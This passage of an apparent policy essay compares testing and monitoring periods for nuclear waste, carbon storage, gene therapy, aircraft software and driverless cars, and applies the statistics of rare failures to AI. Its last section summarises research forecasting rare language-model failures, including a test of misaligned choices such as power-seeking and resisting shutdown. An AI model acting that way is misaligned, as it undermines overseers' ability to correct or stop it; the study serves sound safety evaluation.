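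The staff argued that 1,000 years is enough for the first group because most of the hazard decays within that time, and what remains is too small to exceed the limits whenever it escapes. This argument is sound only if the initial inventory test covers the period beyond 1,000 years. But the test is much easier than modelling a site for 10,000 years, because it estimates what would happen if the material got out, without predicting when the barriers will fail. An AI law that graded test periods by capability would need a threshold that outsiders could check in a similar way, and OpenAI's proposed perplexity scores would not provide one.

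The operator then calculates doses for every year of the period. In the 2024 draft, the limit for any member of the public is 0.25 millisievert (25 millirem) a year, about a twelfth of what the average American receives from natural sources. Nuclear News reports no change to that limit in the July version. It reports that the NRC replaced a requirement to keep doses to the public and to people on site during operations "as low as reasonably achievable" with references to its general dose limits.

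The dose limit for an inadvertent intruder is 5 millisievert a year, which the July text retains. This is 20 times the limit for the public, but it applies to a person who may be living directly on top of the waste. The 2024 draft lets operators assume that fences, guards and ownership records keep intruders away for at most 100 years after closure.

Sites with significant long-lived material must also analyse the period after 10,000 years. Under the 2024 draft, operators were to understand the later doses and reduce them as far as reasonably achievable, but there was no numerical limit. Nuclear News describes the analysis required in July as "potentially more qualitative". EPA's 2001 rule for Yucca Mountain, whose cut-off the court rejected, also set no numerical limit for the later period.

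Grading the period by hazard may not end the differences among the states. The 2024 draft let existing sites keep following the 1982 analysis requirements, which set no period, if they would not accept significant long-lived material in future. A state could still impose the new requirements, but one with a 500-year analysis might keep it. The July version also gives such sites lighter requirements. An existing site that decides to accept a large amount of long-lived waste would need a new analysis.

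### One site under each period

A hypothetical site buries contaminated clothing and filters, with caesium-137 as the main hazard. Its operator calculates that even if all the long-lived material escaped at once, a neighbour would receive 0.05 millisievert a year. This is below 0.25, so the 1,000-year period applies. The operator's modelled doses are at most 0.08 millisievert for the public and 2 millisievert for an intruder in year 100, both within the limits. By year 1,000 only about one ten-billionth of the caesium is left, and a longer analysis would find no higher dose.

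The operator now agrees to take 5,000 metric tons of depleted uranium. This is far above the 10-ton example, so the site moves to the 10,000-year period. Suppose that the neighbour's dose from the uranium rises in proportion to the radium in the earlier table, up to a maximum of 4 millisievert a year. The result depends on where the analysis stops:

| End of the analysis | Highest dose from the uranium by then (millisievert a year) | Result against a limit of 0.25 |
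|---|---|---|
| 500 years | Under 0.001 | Pass |
| 1,000 years | 0.001 | Pass |
| 10,000 years | 0.05 | Pass |
| Time of peak dose | 4 | Fail |

The dose first exceeds 0.25 millisievert after about 38,000 years. The longer of the two proposed periods therefore produces the same result here as the 500-year analysis, but gives the regulator a much better warning that the dose is rising.

The July proposal also lets operators set their own waste acceptance criteria from an analysis of the site. In this example, the uranium dose in year 10,000 is about a fifth of the limit. An operator that based its criteria on the limit alone could accept almost five times as much uranium, and the eventual peak would be about 19 millisievert a year, roughly six times what the average American receives from nature. A flexible performance objective can magnify the effect of a cut-off, because the operator can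 accept more waste until the dose before the cut-off reaches the limit. The only safeguard against this is the analysis of later years, and its effect would depend on how firmly the regulator acted on it.

The example is greatly simplified. Real doses depend on how water and radon move, and over hundreds of thousands of years erosion could expose a shallow trench or scatter its contents. The peak of 4 millisieverts is therefore much less certain than the dose in year 1,000. This is a reason to loosen the limit for later years, as at Yucca Mountain, but not to drop it.

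### Comments on the period and the final rule

Few of the recent objections concern the length of the two periods. The American Nuclear Society, which supports the rule overall, objected that its wording is too certain. The proposal says an intruder assessment "demonstrates" that no intruder "will" receive a dose above the limit during the compliance period. The society argued that nobody can know this so far ahead, because the assessment relies on simplified scenarios about what people will do. It suggested saying that the assessment "projects" doses under certain assumptions.

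The society's proposed wording better reflects what a model can show. But another of its clauses would require only "a low likelihood" that an intruder will disturb the waste, without specifying how low, and that number matters a lot for a tail risk.

The society also opposed a fixed rule requiring operators to bury significant long-lived waste at least five metres deep. It wanted the depth to depend on each site's geology, barriers and waste, but it did not make the same argument about the fixed periods. The two positions are compatible because evidence from a site can show how deep is deep enough, while how far ahead to protect people is partly a policy decision.

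The Nuclear Innovation Alliance was "generally supportive" of the proposal. In her summary of the group's comments, the alliance's Miranda McGuire listed compliance periods among its areas of concern but did not explain the concern. The NRC's *Meeting Summary of the July 14, 2026, Public Meeting* (2026) records no objection to the periods from the roughly 215 participants, who asked mainly about waste more hazardous than Class C and who would license its disposal.

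The lack of objections is only weak evidence that people accept the periods. The NRC allowed 45 days for comments, whereas it allowed 120 days for the 2015 proposal and later reopened that comment period for almost another month. Its staff said the schedule left no time for multiple public meetings, even though participants had asked about one in Andrews, Texas, which has an existing site. When the NRC consulted on the more hazardous waste in 2019, people's concerns included the compliance period for long-lived material.

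The schedule comes from an executive order of May 2025, which required the NRC to finish revising its regulations within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Public Meeting* (2026). In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) estimated that the proposed rule would appear on 30 June and the final rule on 15 December 2026, about three weeks after the deadline. The proposal appeared on 1 July. No final rule had appeared by 4 December 2026, so the 1982 rule, which sets no assessment period, still applied.

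## Carbon dioxide storage and gene therapy: how long to watch afterwards

Regulators of nuclear waste rely mostly on calculation. But carbon dioxide wells and gene therapies can cause harm within years or decades, and regulators of both ask for monitoring and must decide when it can end. The US rule for carbon dioxide wells sets a default of 50 years but lets the operator argue for a different period. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends up to 5 or 15 years of follow-up for most long-lasting gene therapies, depending mainly on the type of product.

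### The 50-year default for carbon dioxide wells

Companies store carbon dioxide by pumping it deep underground into porous rock, beneath a denser layer that should hold it in. The gas spreads through the rock as a plume and raises the pressure of the salty water around it. US regulators worry mainly that the gas or salty water will rise into underground drinking water, for example through a fault or an old well.

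This hazard should fall after injection stops, because the pressure drops and less of the gas can move as some of it lodges in tiny pores, dissolves in the water or turns into minerals. It therefore makes sense to stop monitoring at some point, as long as someone can tell when the hazard is small enough.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-injection site care and site closure* requires operators to monitor a site for at least 50 years after injection ends, unless the regulator (EPA or a state that runs its own programme) approves an alternative. An operator can argue for a different period when it applies for its permit. Once monitoring has begun, it can also ask to close the site early, and the regulator may agree if there is substantial evidence that the site no longer endangers drinking water. An operator that cannot show by year 50 that the site is safe has to keep monitoring until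 it can. The 50-year default was still in force in June 2026.

To win an alternative period in advance, the operator must document:

- its computer model of how far the gas and the raised pressure will spread
- how long the pressure will take to fall far enough that it cannot force fluid into drinking water
- how fast the plume will move and when it will stop
- the processes that will trap the gas at this particular site
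- how quickly those processes will work
- laboratory or field studies that support the claims about trapping
- the thickness and soundness of the rock layer above, including the absence of faults or fractures that would let fluid through
- possible escape routes, including the project's own injection and monitoring wells
- the construction of the wells and the quality of the plugs in abandoned ones nearby
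- the distance to the nearest underground drinking water
- anything else the regulator requires for the site

The rule also requires the operator to calibrate its models where enough data exist, use reasonably conservative values where it has no measurements from the site, and test how much the main uncertainties change the result. These requirements matter because the regulator approves the alternative period during permitting, before anyone has seen how the site behaves after injection.

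### Ten years instead of 50

Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an agribusiness company, operates the first US wells for permanent carbon dioxide storage, in Decatur, Illinois. For one of them, EPA's *Post-Injection Site Care and Site Closure Plan* (2017) sets ten years of monitoring after injection ends. To support this period, ADM used modelling that predicted the pressure at the well would fall rapidly in the first four years and return to its original level within ten. It also relied on the local geology, how it had built its wells and the distance to drinking water.

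During those ten years, ADM must sample groundwater annually and run large seismic surveys in years 1 and 10. It must also lower instruments into its wells in years 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 to locate the gas. Some pressure gauges run continuously for three years, after which ADM takes one reading a year.

To stop monitoring after year 10, ADM must send EPA a report comparing the plume's measured position and movement, and the fall in pressure, with what the model predicted. EPA must then agree that the site does not endanger drinking water. Ten years of data can show whether the model was right while the pressure was changing fastest. If it was, that is a reason to trust its predictions for later years, such as year 40, which the data cannot show directly. The monitoring period therefore needs to be long enough to test the model, even if that is much shorter than the time over which harm could occur.

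In an application for three more wells, ADM (2023) projected a slower decline. The area of raised pressure would keep growing for several years after injection, peak by 2048 and shrink to less than half its peak size by 2088. ADM nevertheless requested ten years of monitoring, which would end decades before 2088. It cited its modelling and the site's geology, and noted that ten years was consistent with the period already approved for its first four wells.

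The request may still be justified, because the rule's test is whether the pressure can force fluid into drinking water, and that may stop being possible long before the pressure returns to normal. But the reference to earlier approvals shows how an exception can become the new default, when an operator wins a short period with evidence from one site and the next application starts from that period. ADM's permits are one company's experience, so they don't show how often regulators agree to shorten the 50 years.

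ADM's wells have since leaked. In August 2025, EPA alleged in an order that ADM had failed to monitor its injection well as its permit required, and that injected fluid had moved into an unauthorised zone about 5,000 feet below the surface. EPA said this had not put public health at risk. ADM attributed the leak to corrosion in a deep monitoring well, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *First US CO2 Injection Well Violates Permit*. The local television station WAND later reported that ADM was restarting injection and that drinking water was unaffected.

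The leak happened during the project's operating years, so it is not evidence that ten years of monitoring afterwards is too short. But it involved corrosion, which gets worse with age, whereas ADM's model describes pressure, which falls after injection stops. Longer monitoring would catch more leaks of this kind, but it would also keep the monitoring wells open longer, since operators plug them only after the regulator authorises closure. The best monitoring period for a site therefore depends on the condition of its wells as well as on the gas.

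### Europe's 20-year minimum

The European Union's *Directive 2009/31/EC* (2009) sets a minimum period between the closure of a carbon dioxide storage site and the transfer of the operator's legal obligations to the state. The operator remains responsible for the site until the transfer. The directive's chapter on *Operation, closure and post-closure obligations* allows the transfer if all available evidence indicates that the gas will stay completely and permanently contained. The operator must also have sealed the site, removed the injection equipment and met its financial obligations. The national authority chooses the minimum period, which must be at least 20 years unless the authority is convinced earlier that the gas is permanently contained.

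The exception makes the 20-year minimum weaker than it looks. The operator can never transfer responsibility without good enough evidence of containment, and once that evidence exists, the authority may waive the remaining years. The minimum probably still has some effect, because an official who approves a transfer in year 8 has to defend approving it early, while one who approves it in year 20 does not. Guidance from the European Commission (2016) repeats both the minimum and the exception.

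Nepveu, in *Transfer of responsibility of CO2 storage sites*, goes further and calls the added value of such a delay "basically nil". He argues that the operator must already have made a convincing safety case to get its permit, and that modelling and monitoring during injection then add to the evidence. This is a good argument against requiring exactly 20 years, but a weaker one against requiring any wait, because nobody can check whether the pressure falls as predicted until injection stops. At a site like ADM's, the first few years would provide most of that information, and years 15 to 20 would add little.

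EU rules require authorities to inspect a carbon dioxide storage site at least once a year until three years after closure, and then every five years until the transfer of responsibility. A leak or significant irregularity triggers an extra inspection.

Other US waste rules place the burden differently. Operators of hazardous waste landfills normally provide 30 years of care after closure, and EPA or the state can shorten or extend that period case by case. For wells that inject hazardous waste, the Code of Federal Regulations (2003) set no fixed number of years. Operators had to continue any groundwater monitoring in their permit until the pressure had fallen enough that the well no longer affected the lowest source of drinking water. This purely risk-informed period is only as reliable as the operator's ability to measure pressure, and it gives nobody a date to plan or budget around.

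### Follow-up by product type in gene therapy

Gene therapy changes how a patient's cells work by delivering genetic material to them, often inside a modified virus called a vector. Some vectors insert the new DNA into the patient's chromosomes, where it can switch on a nearby gene that controls cell growth and eventually cause cancer. Patients cannot stop the treatment, because the altered cells stay in the body.

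FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) recommends how long developers should follow the people they treat in trials. The recommendations are not legally binding. They amount to a graded period, as in the proposed rule for low-level radioactive waste:

| Type of product | Effect on the patient's DNA | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Lentiviral and gammaretroviral vectors | Insert DNA into the chromosomes | 15 years |
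| Genome editing | Changes DNA permanently | Up to 15 years |
| Herpes virus vectors that can lie dormant | Do not normally insert DNA, but can reactivate | Up to 15 years |
| Adeno-associated virus (AAV) vectors | Seldom insert DNA | Up to 5 years, depending on the product |
| Plasmids (small rings of DNA), RNA | Do not normally insert DNA | Usually none |

The FDA first recommended up to 15 years of follow-up in 2006, after three meetings of its advisers and a public workshop. Under the 2006 version, developers examined patients yearly for at least five years, then questioned them yearly for ten more, by questionnaire if necessary. The European Medicines Agency also takes a risk-based approach, with 15 years for vectors that insert DNA, according to *Refine gene therapy follow up guidance, expert says*, published by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

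Evidence about the individual product can also affect the length of follow-up. The FDA asks developers whether the product edits the genome, persists in the body, inserts itself into DNA or can reactivate after lying dormant. If a sensitive animal test for persistence finds no trace of the product, or finds amounts that decline over time, the risk of late harm is low and patients may need no follow-up. During a study, a developer can also propose a different duration and justify it to the FDA using what it has learned. Usually, though, the type of vector determines the period, and monitoring ends when that period is over.

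The FDA still listed this guidance as final in February 2026, according to an agency notice. A newer draft on monitoring after approval refers to the guidance throughout, according to Mondaq's *Strengthening Postapproval Monitoring*. The periods have stayed the same while new evidence of late harm has accumulated.

### Blood cancers after Skysona

The clearest numbers come from elivaldogene autotemcel, which bluebird bio sells as Skysona. It treats boys with early cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that progressively damages the brain. Doctors collect a boy's blood stem cells, and a laboratory uses a lentiviral vector to insert a working copy of the faulty gene into them. Doctors then destroy the boy's bone marrow with chemotherapy and return the altered cells, which produce his blood from then on.

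The FDA approved Skysona in September 2022 based on how many boys survived for 24 months without a major disability. Among boys who had developed symptoms, an estimated 72% did so with treatment and 43% without it. These figures come from only 11 treated and seven untreated boys, so they are very uncertain. According to the product's label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, half of the 67 treated boys had been followed for 24 months or less at approval, which was about long enough to see the benefit but not the main harm.

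By then, doctors had diagnosed three of the 67 boys (4%) with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia. The FDA (2025) reported in August 2025 that ten of the 67 (15%) had developed a blood cancer by that July. The diagnoses came between 14 months and 10 years after treatment. Nine of the ten needed a stem cell transplant from a donor, and one died of causes related to the cancer treatment. Some became ill before Skysona had had time to help them.

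Duncan, Bledsoe and colleagues, in *Hematologic Cancer after Gene Therapy for Cerebral Adrenoleukodystrophy*, gave the timing of the first seven cases: 14, 26, 28, 36, 42, 57 and 92 months after treatment. A shorter follow-up would have found the following:

| Follow-up after treatment | Found among the first seven | Missed among the first seven | Missed among all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 6 | At least 7 |
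| 5 years | 6 | 1 | At least 2 |
| 15 years | 7 | 0 | None so far |

The last column gives minimum numbers because the exact timing is public for only one of the three later cases, which was diagnosed at 10 years. Based on the first seven cases, a two-year window would have caught one cancer among 67 boys, or 1.5%, which the FDA might reasonably have treated as bad luck. A five-year window would have revealed the problem but understated it.

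It is not yet known whether the 15-year window is long enough, because nobody has reached the end of it. The longest follow-up at approval was 88 months, so by July 2025 no boy could have been followed for close to 15 years. A case at 10 years is therefore near the limit of what anyone has observed, and more cases may follow.

The delay probably reflects how these cancers develop. The vector inserts itself at different places in the DNA of different cells, including in MECOM, a gene that can drive cancer. A cell with a harmful insertion multiplies, and its descendants, called a clone, make up a growing share of the blood. Duncan and colleagues found MECOM insertions in the dominant clones of five of the six patients with data. Six of the seven patients also had other mutations, not caused by the vector's insertion, which take time to accumulate in a clone.

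The history of the vector also shows the limits of judging a product by its class, since two products in the same 15-year class can have quite different hazards. After leukaemias in earlier trials, which used a different family of viruses, developers redesigned their vectors. The FDA's 2020 guidance describes "self-inactivating" vectors, which are less likely to switch on neighbouring genes, and Skysona uses one. The guidance also mentions non-viral promoters as a way to reduce the danger, but Skysona's promoter, the stretch of DNA that turns the inserted gene on, is a modified viral one.

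The risk from the same product may also vary between trials. Six of the first seven cancers occurred among the 35 boys in the second trial and one among the 32 in the first, even though boys in the first trial had generally had longer to develop a late cancer. The trials used different drugs to prepare the boys for treatment, but with only seven cases, the difference could still be due to chance.

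In response, the FDA restricted Skysona to boys without a matched stem cell donor. It had already required the company to run a 15-year safety study as a condition of approval. Under the current label, doctors should monitor patients for life. For at least the first 15 years, they should take a blood count every three months and look for growing clones at least once a year. However, families are encouraged but not required to join the company's study, so even a long monitoring period misses patients who never enrol or who drop out.

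### Late tumours in the five-year class

In 2020, the FDA considered AAV vectors lower-risk because they seldom insert themselves into DNA, and follow-up of patients since 2006 supported this. Several events in 2026 have made that judgment less certain.

One involved RGX-111, Regenxbio's AAV therapy for a rare inherited disease. Doctors found a brain tumour in a five-year-old who had received it four years earlier, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Regenxbio's gene therapy in Hunter syndrome, leaving CEO 'concerned'* (2026). The vector had inserted part of its DNA into a known cancer gene and made that gene more active, though Regenxbio said it needed more research to establish how much this had contributed to the tumour. The child had no symptoms and was doing well after surgeons removed the tumour. *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado,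 2026) reports that in August the FDA halted trials of a related Regenxbio therapy for the second time that year, after investigators found masses on the spines of five patients.

Zolgensma, an AAV gene therapy from Novartis, treats spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. In November 2026, Novartis confirmed nine reports of tumours in treated patients (McKenzie, 2026, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*). Tests on two of the cases found evidence that the vector had inserted into the patient's DNA (Gardner, 2026, *Novartis reveals cancer cases possibly linked to gene therapy Zolgensma*).

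Establishing a rate from the nine reports would also require knowing how many patients were treated, how long each had been followed, and how many tumours children of that age develop anyway. The two patients with inserted DNA are stronger evidence than the other seven, but an insertion alone does not prove that the vector caused the tumour.

These cases still show a weakness of setting a short follow-up period by product class. If developers stop following AAV patients after five years, they will have little systematic evidence about tumours in year 8, and the lack of evidence will make five years look long enough. The FDA's guidance allows new data to change a product's classification, but a short period makes those data less likely to be collected. The tumour in the RGX-111 patient, who had no symptoms, was found only one year before a five-year period would have ended.

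### Why one kind of monitoring can end on evidence

A carbon dioxide operator stops monitoring when it has shown that the site is stable, whereas a gene therapy developer usually stops after a set number of years, without having to show that the patients are out of danger. This difference is partly justified by what regulators can measure. The pressure in the rock is closely linked to the hazard and falls after injection, and operators can measure whether it has fallen as predicted.

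Inserted DNA has no equivalent, because it remains for as long as the altered cells and their descendants survive. The closest thing to a pressure reading is clone size. All ten boys with cancer had dominant clones at diagnosis, and the label advises doctors to consider extra tests when a clone is growing, especially if it reaches 10% and carries an insertion in MECOM or a similar gene. Clone size is therefore a useful trigger for closer monitoring but a poor basis for ending it, since every boy treated in the trials has insertions in MECOM and nobody knows which insertions will lead to cancer.

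The FDA relies on evidence where it can measure a declining hazard. A therapy that disappears from the body, for example, may need no long follow-up. The product's class and a fixed follow-up period matter most when the product persists and scientists cannot yet tell a safe patient from one who will become ill in year 9.

Frontier AI models seem closer to the second situation. A developer can count incidents, but a falling count is weaker evidence than a falling pressure, because new tools can raise the hazard again. Developers can end most of the exposure to a model they host themselves by withdrawing it, but they cannot recall a model once they have published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The hazard from a published model can therefore outlast any monitoring period the developer can carry out.

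## How much testing shows that a failure is rare

Monitoring after release detects a catastrophic failure only once it has happened, so regulators would like evidence from the test period that such failures are rare enough. The simplest evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. Showing a lower failure rate takes more tests, and for the rates that matter most in aviation, driving and AI, the number needed is usually too large to complete before release.

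### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each test, and that the tests are independent, so the result of one does not affect another. The chance of a clean run of n tests is then (1 − p)^n, as in the first section. A clean run is evidence against a high p, because a system that often failed would hardly ever produce one. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

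(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate when n tests produce no failures, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero.

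According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to apply the rule of three to side effects that nobody saw in their trials. The rule can make a side effect look more common than it is. If none of 3,000 patients had the side effect, the rule gives an upper bound of one in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked and how long they followed the patients.

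In the Skysona trials, for example, none of the 67 boys was diagnosed with blood cancer in the first year, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4.5% on the risk that year. The bound was correct, but it did not cover the ten cancers that came later.

### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean fewer than one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, software would have to run for about three billion hours without a failure to show this. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines running day and night.

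*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates an even longer time because it uses a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy of a system that just meets this target until it first fails would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and the paper notes that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

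Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could test less by extrapolating. A program fails less often as programmers repair it, and a statistical model of this trend can predict its later reliability. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it to the target failure rate. The line implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Across the experiment's six programs, the times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The extrapolation also ran from about one failure in 1,000 inputs to fewer than one in 100 trillion, with no data in between.

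Redundancy does not solve the problem either. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Engineers use this reasoning for duplicate hardware, but Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can show by experiment that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates. They added that experiments with several versions of a program had cast doubt on the assumption of independence.

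Running tests faster than real time helps if a system receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could reach their target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so its tests cannot run much faster than real time. AI developers are better placed because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But a person or program must judge whether each answer was a failure, and Butler and Finelli warned that this often takes longer than running the test.

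Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software researchers at City University, London, published a similar analysis the same year. Their *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) argues that the reliability people require of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They later wrote, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that the paper grew out of requirements for less than one failure in a billion hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

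Aviation regulators therefore do not ask for a measured failure rate for software. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, grades programs by how severe the consequences of a failure would be and requires more checks for higher grades. In the top grade, developers must trace the code to written requirements and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Someone other than the developer must check much of the work. Critics have pointed out that this testing is extremely expensive and that studies had not established how much it helps.

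The one-in-a-billion objective still applies to the aircraft's systems as a whole. Engineers can calculate how much hardware contributes to the risk of failure, but for software the regulator accepts evidence of how carefully the developer worked. According to *Design for Validation*, the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

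This approach would be hard to copy for a language model. An inspector can compare flight software's code with its written requirements, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement. An AI regulator could still check how carefully a developer worked, but it would learn less about the product from doing so.

### Driverless cars

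*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock at the US research organisation RAND, applies the same calculation to driverless cars. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the distance would fall to about 64 million miles.

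Estimating the death rate takes more driving than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure its death rate to within 20%, because the estimate would need about 96 deaths. The same 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to bound the injury rate.

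When RAND published its report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. This is just short of RAND's figure, but at least one crash in those miles was fatal. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him and drove off, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

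Waymo's car may not have been at fault, but both RAND's benchmark and Waymo's own comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. With one failure instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7. The upper bound on Waymo's death rate is then about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the 1.09 for human drivers. The simple estimate, one death in 271 million miles, is about a third of the human rate. The mileage is encouraging but does not yet prove that the cars kill fewer people, and another death would raise both the estimate and the upper bound. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that Waymo has not driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

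The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Waymo made the comparison itself, and it raises the human injury figures by 32% to allow for unreported crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that the comparison leaves out motorways and cannot adjust for every difference, such as the time of day.

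An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, supports the general result. It covered about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, though, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

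Most of this evidence came from commercial service. At Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, 275 million miles takes less than a year and a half. No test fleet of 100 cars could have matched that pace before release. Regulators learned about injuries first and are only now learning about deaths. This works for cars because serious and fatal crashes have much the same causes, so a low rate of serious crashes suggests a low rate of fatal ones. For AI, it is less clear which common failures would predict a catastrophe.

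### Forecasting rare failures in language models

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests of a language model and finds no failures. The model could still fail in up to three of every 10,000 uses. If people use it a million times a day, it could fail up to 300 times a day.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
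| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | About one a year |

Evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures at a much larger scale from a small evaluation by getting more information out of each test.

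A model can answer the same query differently each time, but an ordinary test records only whether one answer was a failure. Jones and colleagues instead measure the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 and answers it once, a single test will probably record a refusal, but the elicitation probability is 1%. Two queries that both pass an ordinary test can therefore carry very different risks.

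The researchers then look only at the riskiest queries, because these cause most of the failures. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. For the highest scores, the theory suggests that the share of queries scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), often follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

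log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert ψ back into a probability.

In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of queries in an evaluation of 1,000 have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, or 10 to the power −3. The riskiest single query has 1%, or 10 to the power −2. The tenfold step from one in 100 queries to one in 1,000 has shrunk the exponent by a third. If the line continues, every further tenfold step shrinks it by another third:

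| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

The developer may never have seen a failure in ordinary testing, but it can expect 100,000 queries to include one that fails about one time in eight.

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities this way. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. It is calculated with the first section's formula for cumulative risk, using a different p for each query.

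For their main experiment, they had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets, of up to 90,000 queries for worst-query risk and 500,000 for aggregate risk. As a baseline, they used a simpler method that fits a standard bell curve to all the scores instead of just the highest. Expressed as factors, the average errors were:

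| Forecast | Extreme value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | About 50 times too high or too low | About 230 times |
| Behaviour frequency | About 6 times | About 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk | About 20 times | About 330 times |

The extreme value method is clearly better, but an average error of 50 times is large for a safety limit. Individual results varied widely, and 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within ten times of the truth. Larger evaluations helped. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can falsely reassure a developer.

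The researchers also tested the method on misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But when they averaged over groups of ten questions, the simpler method did about as well. They acknowledged that a model's multiple-choice answers may not show how it would behave in more open situations.

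Its weakest practical result was in choosing between a cheap and an expensive model for finding dangerous queries. The forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. They also tended to overestimate the risk slightly, and the overestimate grew with the forecast's range. Each forecast uses only ten data points, so it is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the evaluation.

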